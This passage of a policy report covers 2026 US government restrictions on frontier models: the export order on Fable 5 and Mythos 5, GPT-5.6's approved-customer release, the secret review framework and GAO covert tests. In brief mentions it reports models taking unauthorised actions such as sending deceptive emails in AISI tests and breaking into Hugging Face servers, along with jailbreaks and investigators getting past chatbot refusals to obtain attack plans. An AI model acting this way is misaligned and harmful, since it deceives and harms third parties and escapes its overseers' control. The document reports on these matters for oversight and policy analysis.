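There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and differed only in its safeguards. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. If the safeguards had failed badly, foreign intelligence services could have exploited the failure within hours, long before the government finished ordinary rule-making. A mistaken shutdown could also be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a power company. Anthropic had Fable 5 running again the day after Lutnick lifted the controls.

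This argument supports a pause of a few days for Fable 5. It does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was given by Anthropic only to chosen defenders. Officials' separate worry about Chinese access might explain it, but they did not make that case publicly. Urgency also does not explain why eighteen days passed without a published reason, because Commerce had time to write down what it had found once staff from both sides were meeting every day.

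Security professionals thought the order did more harm than good. Stamos organised an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to reverse it. More than 80 people had signed by 14 June, and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories feared that companies would remove abilities that defenders use every day, while Chinese developers and state hackers kept theirs. Some of them probably had customers or research that depended on Claude, but they also knew this work better than most officials did. The administration did not help its case by calling Moussouris, who had advised the government for years, a "radical Democrat".

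The complaint about unequal treatment is also strong. CNAS reports that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, which on its face is a more serious kind of failure than the one in Amazon's report. Commerce did not send OpenAI a similar letter. GPT-5.5 is less capable than Mythos 5, so there may have been a good technical reason for the difference, but the department never gave one. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. That made Sacks's denial that the two were connected harder to believe, though it is not evidence that the expulsion motivated Lutnick.

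On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evidence behind the order. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and whether the department had skipped the public notice and interagency consultation that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

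Kessler answered some of this before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and said that none had to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally take part in decisions on export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

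Foreign governments had even less information. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, observed that allied users had learned they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. It contrasted the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model, but on published legal terms. RUSI expected the episode to push poorer countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and to strengthen Europe's efforts to build its own.

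Several critics accepted that the government needs some emergency power. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that officials used blunt remedies because they lacked proportionate ones. The Atlantic Council proposed that an order to suspend a widely used model should require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days without new evidence. The June order ended in less than 30 days, so the expiry rule would not have affected it. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to state on 12 June what the jailbreak could do.

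Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order.

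## The delayed launch of GPT-5.6 and government-approved customers

Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic. At the request of the White House, which did not invoke any law, OpenAI limited the release to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Eight days later, CNBC reported that officials also planned to decide who could join AI companies' programmes for cyber defenders. The White House replied that it does not approve releases.

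### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had offered to cooperate before Commerce acted against Anthropic. In the week Trump signed the June executive order, George Osborne, OpenAI's head of countries, told CNBC that the company would join the voluntary reviews, according to Yellow's *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that by late June OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect to need government approval for each customer.

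The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office made the request, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. A source in a CNN report carried by Hiru News likewise said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. According to Axios, the request was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. In April the White House had opposed adding customers for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had by then announced the model and chosen its first users.

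On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff about the limited release, The Information reported. He said that the government had asked for it and that it was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. He also spoke to Lutnick that day. A source familiar with the situation said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. In a memo on Thursday, Altman wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

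OpenAI's own tests gave officials some reason for concern. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most capable of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much output. In the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets safeguards according to a model's dangers. Mythos Preview had done better against Firefox, but the two companies ran different tests, so the results do not show how far apart the models were.

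The safeguards also deserved scrutiny, given how quickly AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search GPT-5.6 for such jailbreaks.

### How the preview worked

OpenAI executives said that they sent officials a list of proposed customers and got feedback on it, but that they could not share details of how the White House made its decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Approved companies used the model through OpenAI's API or its coding tool, Codex. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon's Bedrock platform was another route. OpenAI planned to add customers the following week, including some abroad. It did not name the first 20, so outsiders could not tell whether they were mainly defenders of important systems or simply large customers.

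OpenAI said publicly only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials received the names and did nothing with them. Altman went further in his memo, as did the company in remarks to reporters. *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, reports OpenAI as saying that only customers approved by the administration would get access. The evidence for customer approval is therefore fairly strong. But the claims about the role of the two White House offices, Lutnick's wish for approval and the comparison with Mythos all depend on unnamed sources. The White House told CNN only that it was working with AI companies on "shared approaches".

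During the preview, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Altman said only that the government was looking for potential problems, so it is unclear whether CAISI focused on the model's hacking ability or its safeguards.

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of its own tests, in which people would attack the model. The company also wanted to learn how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. One safeguard can pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reviews the conversation and determines whether to withhold the answer.

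Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that the general release would come two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." But OpenAI had itself reported a green light from government leaders, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). The official was right about the law, since the June order gives nobody the power to permit a release. But the denial is hard to believe as a description of the previous two weeks, because OpenAI had told its staff and reporters that customers needed approval, and it had held back a product it wanted to sell.

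Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, but did not say what they were. He called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI has a reason to praise officials, because it will soon need their goodwill for its next model. But if Altman's account is accurate, the review was more than a formality.

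### Whether OpenAI had a choice

The government treated the two companies very differently, even though it was worried about similar abilities:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, according to unnamed sources |
| Legal force | A licence requirement, backed by civil and criminal penalties | A request |
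| Notice | A few phone calls on the day | About a month of discussions, although customer approval came as a surprise |
| Who had access | Nobody for two weeks, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 approved companies, then more |
| Length | 18 days until Commerce lifted the requirement | 13 days until general release |

Most of OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a model they had never used, while Anthropic's customers lost models they were already using. The public lost access to those models within ninety minutes of the directive, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn filing by a lawyer at the non-profit Protect Democracy.

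OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, and some of it was, since the company had agreed to government reviews before Commerce gave it any reason to fear an export order. It may also have seen advantages in a delay. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* pointed out that government involvement gives a company some political cover if something later goes wrong.

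Customer approval is harder to call voluntary, because although OpenAI was legally free to refuse, doing so would have been a serious commercial risk. OpenAI objected publicly that the requirement kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become the "long-term default". Altman accepted it as the quickest path to a general release, which makes sense only if refusing would have taken longer. He could see what a longer delay might look like, because Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks. OpenAI could take the possibility of an export order into account even if officials never threatened one. Commerce's legal argument might have failed in court, but OpenAI would have had to fight the case while its new model earned nothing.

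Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding who got the model: "No law. No process. No oversight." The lack of process was a bigger problem for customers than for OpenAI, which could negotiate with Lutnick. A business that officials left off the list had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal.

Investors and executives also disliked the uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Sacks warned that the administration was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The lack of rules probably did more damage than the 13-day delay, which was fairly short even for this industry, because no developer could predict whether its next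 model would get the same treatment.

### The July reports on partner lists

On 17 July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was extending this kind of control. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its own programme for cyber defenders. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, both companies would now need government approval for their partner lists. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), a White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The Next Web and Quartz were repeating CNBC's reporting, so they do not corroborate it.

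One of CNBC's sources said the White House would approve partners through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws it had launched that week. This would be odd, because the law firm Mintz (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a programme for ranking flaws and warning defenders, and the June order deals with trusted partners in a separate section. The source may have confused the two projects, or officials may have decided to run both from the same place.

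The broader claim is more plausible, because Commerce was already deciding who could use one model. In June, Lutnick approved a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5, which Quartz put at about 100. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access after it lifted the export controls. CNBC's sources described a similar arrangement for OpenAI and for future models.

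The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called a place on the lists "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". But the administration still had not published the names of the trusted partners when it finished its framework for reviewing models in August, according to Fortune (2026).

Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September to get records that identify Gold Eagle's participants and legal basis. It was suing four offices, including the two that had reportedly asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. El-Mallawany declared that none of the four had produced any records by that date.

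### GPT-6 Astra and other later launches

Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google gave the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing the model in July. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, followed on 3 September.

OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, and it was the company's first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity risk. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI paused some training after other OpenAI models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July, then slowed Astra's development in August to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives these safety concerns as the reason for the delay and mentions no government request.

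Officials reviewed Astra before its release. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that officials had not asked for any changes (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). When reporters asked how the review worked, Brockman declined to explain because "there's nuances" (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

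The Next Web considered Brockman's assurance weak because OpenAI did not need officials' approval. It had not needed approval for GPT-5.6 either, but it still waited and made changes. OpenAI may have done more of the work in advance this time. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would be "much smoother". Officials may also have examined Astra less closely, but outsiders cannot tell because no account of the review has been published.

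OpenAI then released Astra in stages, much as it had GPT-5.6, but presented the choice of customers as its own. According to Fortune (2026), a small group of testers, including the US government, got the full cyber capabilities first, and OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Selected business customers received a more restricted version on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. The company said starting small would also give it time to add computing capacity.

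Later in September, OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 over security worries (Hale, 2026). The withdrawal alone is not evidence of a government request, since OpenAI had slowed GPT-6.2 Astra under its own policy. According to Willison, OpenAI offered Astra through its API as soon as it introduced the model. Officials could still have tested it beforehand.

Before releasing Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, Google and Anthropic had both promised the government early access. Google did so in its May agreement with CAISI, and Anthropic did so as the export controls ended. Officials therefore probably saw both models early, but the promises do not establish that they reviewed the models or that the government had any say over the first customers.

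## The unpublished review framework and the dispute over licensing

Trump's June order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design the process for reviewing frontier models before release. On 3 August the White House said officials had met the deadline, but it did not publish the framework. Outsiders know about it only from people who attended closed meetings and from almost entirely redacted records. Critics on the left and right argue that companies now need government approval to release a model, which they call de facto licensing. The administration denies this.

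### What the framework reportedly requires

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw the framework first, reviewing a draft in late July and sending back edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On 4 August officials went over the framework at the White House with these three companies, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, though a source told her that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. It was unclear whether the text was final, since the White House called it complete but Forlini described the companies as reviewing a current draft.

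According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Trump's June order instead based coverage on hacking ability alone, for both open and closed models, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. Axios' sources may have been summarising loosely, and the NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability may still decide which models are covered. Either way, a company that knew only this definition could not tell whether its next model was covered.

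Officials from several agencies jointly review the model for up to 30 days, while it stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule goes well beyond the June order. AI companies use their unreleased models to write code and do research, so restricting access for up to 30 days would slow their other work as well as the launch. It would also reduce the chance of an accident inside the company before anyone outside had examined the model.

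Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewers learn more from a finished model because they can test it with the safeguards that customers will meet. But the developer has little time left to fix a serious problem, and every day of review delays a product that is ready to sell. The June order had allowed companies to ask about models still in development, which would have avoided some of this delay.

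The administration has not disclosed which organisations count as trusted partners or what happens after a bad test result. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say when companies would start using the framework.

### The complaint from open-weight developers

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Some people in the industry thought this would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others told Nolan that the exclusion could hurt open-weight developers if customers came to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A bank, for example, might choose a model that federal officials had examined over one that was just as safe. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could volunteer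 a model for review.

These developers also had little chance to object while officials were writing the rules. Semafor's Ashley Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. They had at least one ally in Nvidia, which sent staff to the August meeting. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

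Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so it makes sense to leave released ones alone. This also makes review before release more important for open-weight models than for closed ones, which a company such as OpenAI can patch or withdraw if testers find a problem later. The exclusion also leaves the strongest Chinese models, which are mostly open-weight, outside the process, although Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer them. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

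### Demands for the text

On the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, five Democratic senators asked six senior officials to explain the government's policy on restricting models. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly signed the letter, published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). They accepted that government "cannot be passive" about models with dangerous abilities and that officials might have had good security reasons for acting in June, but they complained that nobody could predict the next intervention.

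The letter asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. The senators asked what the standards were for restricting a model, what legal powers supported a restriction, and which agency was in charge. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could submit evidence or appeal. Another question was what law allowed officials to request changes to a model informally while raising the possibility of an export control, and how they recorded these requests. Altman had mentioned "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after talks with the government, and the public still does not know what they were.

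The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after Commerce's order against Anthropic. One company's share price is weak evidence, because investors may have had other reasons to buy. But the concern is reasonable, because a foreign hospital that builds its software on an American model has to consider whether it could lose access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did.

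On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a non-profit that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, led the appeal with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour light regulation, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which favour stronger regulation. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and said Congress needed the text to write its own law.

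By mid-September, Protect Democracy's lawsuit had led the government to release 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

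### What needs to be secret

The order classifies the tests of hacking ability and the threshold on them, with good reason. Published tests could help attackers choose a model, help developers tune one to pass, and expose how the NSA breaks into computers. Some tests might use unpatched flaws. Publishing the threshold would also let foreign intelligence services estimate how much hacking ability American officials think their defences can withstand.

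Other tests could not be public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave CNN the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. The questions in such a test could reveal that information.

Axios pointed out that the order does not classify the framework itself. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government does not have to publish every unclassified document, but that is not a reason to withhold this one. Publishing the deadline for an answer, the name of the office in charge or the procedure for an appeal would not help anyone attack a computer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

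Some people in Washington told CNN's Hadas Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the administration was trying to stay flexible because a detailed system might soon be out of date. Given how quickly models improved in 2026, this is a fair argument against fixed technical thresholds. It is a less convincing argument against publishing the rules, since officials can revise a rule after publishing it. Leaving a rule unpublished gives officials more flexibility only because companies and customers cannot hold them to it.

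### The case that voluntary review has become licensing

The most detailed version of the licensing argument comes from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by a left-leaning think tank. But Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, had made much the same case on 26 June, before the framework existed. In outline, the argument has four steps:

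1. Officials have the power to punish a company that releases a model against their wishes.
2. They have already used that power once.
3. Companies cannot see the criteria that officials apply.
4. Companies therefore wait for consent, although no law requires it.

**The power to punish.** Commerce can send an is-informed letter with immediate effect, and the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from defence work. The administration replies that the review itself carries no penalty. The June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing", and a White House official said in July that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company. Both statements are accurate about the order, but they don't answer the argument about punishment, which depends on export and procurement powers that the order leaves in place. Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, linked the review to his bureau's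 powers when he told Congress that companies now knew about its "tools" if they did not follow the process.

Officials say the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an emergency response to a jailbreak, issued reluctantly after Anthropic refused to act, and not a punishment. Anthropic disputes that it refused. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. This concession does little to weaken its argument, because even a justified shutdown shows other companies what Commerce can do. But it is hard to predict from one case how often Commerce would do it again. By late August Trump had told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, according to CNN. This may reassure Anthropic, but it also suggests that a company's position depends heavily on the president's view of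 it.

The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in June that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Officials have said since August that the companies concerned do know, because the government briefed them and took their comments. This is partly right, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have read more of the rules than anyone else outside government and had a chance to change them. But if the framework leaves "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" undefined, even these companies cannot predict how officials will apply it. Smaller companies know less, though many of their models are probably too weak for the review to cover.

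To argue that AI companies believe they need government consent to release models, the Center for American Progress relies mainly on the case of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the government's request two weeks after the export order against Anthropic. The White House denied that it had granted permission or that OpenAI needed any. The think tank considers it "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is very likely, but OpenAI had agreed to voluntary reviews before the export order. One of Axios' sources said companies took part in the reviews because they wanted to be in the government's "good graces". A company can want official goodwill for many reasons, including contracts, without believing that it needs consent for each release.

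The argument is strong for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had told its staff that officials were approving customers one at a time. It is weaker for the autumn launches. OpenAI said officials asked for no changes to GPT-6 Astra, and there has been no public case since July of the government delaying a model that its developer wanted to release. That record is consistent with a light voluntary review, but also with a licensing system in which companies settle disagreements with officials before announcing a launch date. The framework's text and a list of the reviews, with their dates and results, would help to distinguish the two.

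Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that Trump seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. Unlike Trump's order, Biden's rules required companies to report on their models, but companies could read those rules and knew that filing a report was enough. The Center for American Progress also called the Biden requirements small by comparison.

Officials who exercise discretion in secret could also use it to do political favours. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines officials delaying one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened. The list of partners still matters, because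 outsiders could not detect such favouritism while it is secret.

### The request to hold models back from British testers

In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers. People in industry had asked in May whether companies could let allied governments test a model during the American review. In August Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments among the framework's unresolved issues. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' article on licensing.

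Such a request has plausible reasons. An unreleased model is valuable, and each government that holds a copy or an account gives thieves another target. Officials might also want time to fix American weaknesses before sharing a tool that finds them, even with a close ally. Accidents during testing are another concern. In July the British AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

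The loss of British testing would be serious, because AISI has done some of the most useful work on these models, including its tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It has about three times as many staff as Commerce's testing centre, according to CNN. It publishes many of its results, which the American centre had largely stopped doing by then. If the companies complied, the public would lose a source of evidence that neither the companies nor the White House controls.

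The episode is also relevant to the licensing dispute. The June order gives the White House no authority over which other governments a developer invites to test its models. A company that agreed to such a request would be accepting a restriction on its product because officials had asked, much as OpenAI did in June.

### The Commerce testing centre's name and independence

CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, lost influence just as pre-release testing became government policy. The White House told the centre to delete its May announcement of new testing agreements because the text would conflict with the coming executive order, according to Hadas Gold. Commerce had not explained the deletion at the time. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

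In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause may not have been immediate or complete, since CAISI's NIST page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. By August, members of Congress were asking why reports on AI safety had stopped.

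Staff kept testing models in the meantime. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but no power, since neither companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings. Some officials wanted the NSA to take over the testing. Others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

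On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI then took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The centre's mission barely changed, and NIST still calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The 2025 renaming, which removed the word "safety", had more to do with policy.

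A change in the centre's supervision may matter more. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), does not name the office and relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The report is credible, but it is unconfirmed because the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

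Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the AI companies. Others thought that working more closely with the White House could bring the centre more of the attention and money it needs. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is also serving as the centre's acting director.

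CAISI was never fully insulated from politics, because it belongs to a department whose secretary had personally ordered Anthropic to restrict its models. But its public reports had let outsiders compare its findings with officials' claims. In June, by contrast, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers thought Fable 5's safeguards were very strong, and outsiders could not check this because there was no published assessment. With the reports paused, they would have no way to tell whether the White House had changed a conclusion.

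### Remedies

Publishing the criteria would be the easiest reform. The White House could release the framework now and keep the tests and threshold classified, broadly as the September coalition proposed. Smaller companies would learn whether they could take part, and customers would know roughly how long a launch might take. Publication would also make it easier to see when officials had departed from their own rules, though it would not stop Commerce from sending another is-informed letter.

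Deadlines would protect companies from indefinite delay. The June order limits the government's access to 30 days but does not say how quickly the NSA must decide whether a model is covered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a stricter proposal, under which Commerce's centre would have to test every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran late. But the institute points out that the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's capacity allowed. With a staff of about 30, the centre might miss the deadline for the models that needed the most testing.

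The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any restriction on a model. It also wants mandatory disclosure and possibly a congressional override. Judicial review would help a company that had received a written order, as Anthropic had. It would do less for a company in OpenAI's position, because one that delays a launch after a phone call has no order to challenge. Review would therefore work best if the law also required officials to put every request in writing, as the senators' question about informal changes implied. Courts are also slow compared with the industry. Commerce withdrew its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, while Anthropic waited more than five months for a San Francisco court's final judgment against the Pentagon.

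A statute could combine these protections and settle who is in charge. The five senators wanted Congress to pass one, and the Center for American Progress suggested that it include a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring one of the bills before Congress, wants the work done in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A statute would make an informal system formal, which is why some opponents of licensing are wary of it. Unlike the June order, it would also protect companies with limits that a new president or an angry official could not simply ignore.

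The remaining option is no government review. Daniel Lyons argued in May that Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview made official vetting unnecessary. Abolishing the framework would still leave a risk of de facto licensing, because Commerce would keep its export powers. Officials would just know less about a model when deciding whether to use those powers. Anyone who wants the government out of release decisions would also need Congress to limit Commerce's export powers.

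The administration moved towards industry self-regulation in the autumn. When it announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the Associated Press found in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. In early October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force that includes Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

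Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that six frontier developers are part of the accord and that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. Such a body could write clearer technical criteria than officials have produced. If the same few companies ran it, smaller developers would have a complaint similar to the one they made in August, because their largest competitors would be setting the rules.

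## Government tests of attack planning, and the warning on biological weapons

On 18 November 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, published the results of covert tests in which its investigators got four popular chatbots to help plan bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. In June the heads of several leading AI companies had warned Congress that AI might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain. Officials did not restrict or delay any model because of the tests or the warning, although they repeatedly intervened that year over models that were good at hacking.

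### GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to look into the malicious use of commercial AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the investigators chose two scenarios with the help of experts: a home-made bomb meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They took the four most-used platforms as of April (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. They replaced the platforms' names with letters, so readers cannot tell which company's product wrote which plan.

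All four platforms suggested a method and specific targets. Both bombing plans included an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans gave only a season. Each platform took less than 12 hours, though GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

In every test, the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common. GAO removed specific results and details of the models from the public version to prevent misuse, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

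Nobody could safely try out the plans, so GAO first agreed with experts on which parts it could check. Its staff then did their own research, watched some of the locations and interviewed specialists, including a bomb squad commander from a large metropolitan area. They found that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), an Associated Press report. GAO still judged that all four platforms had given enough information to plan and carry out an attack.

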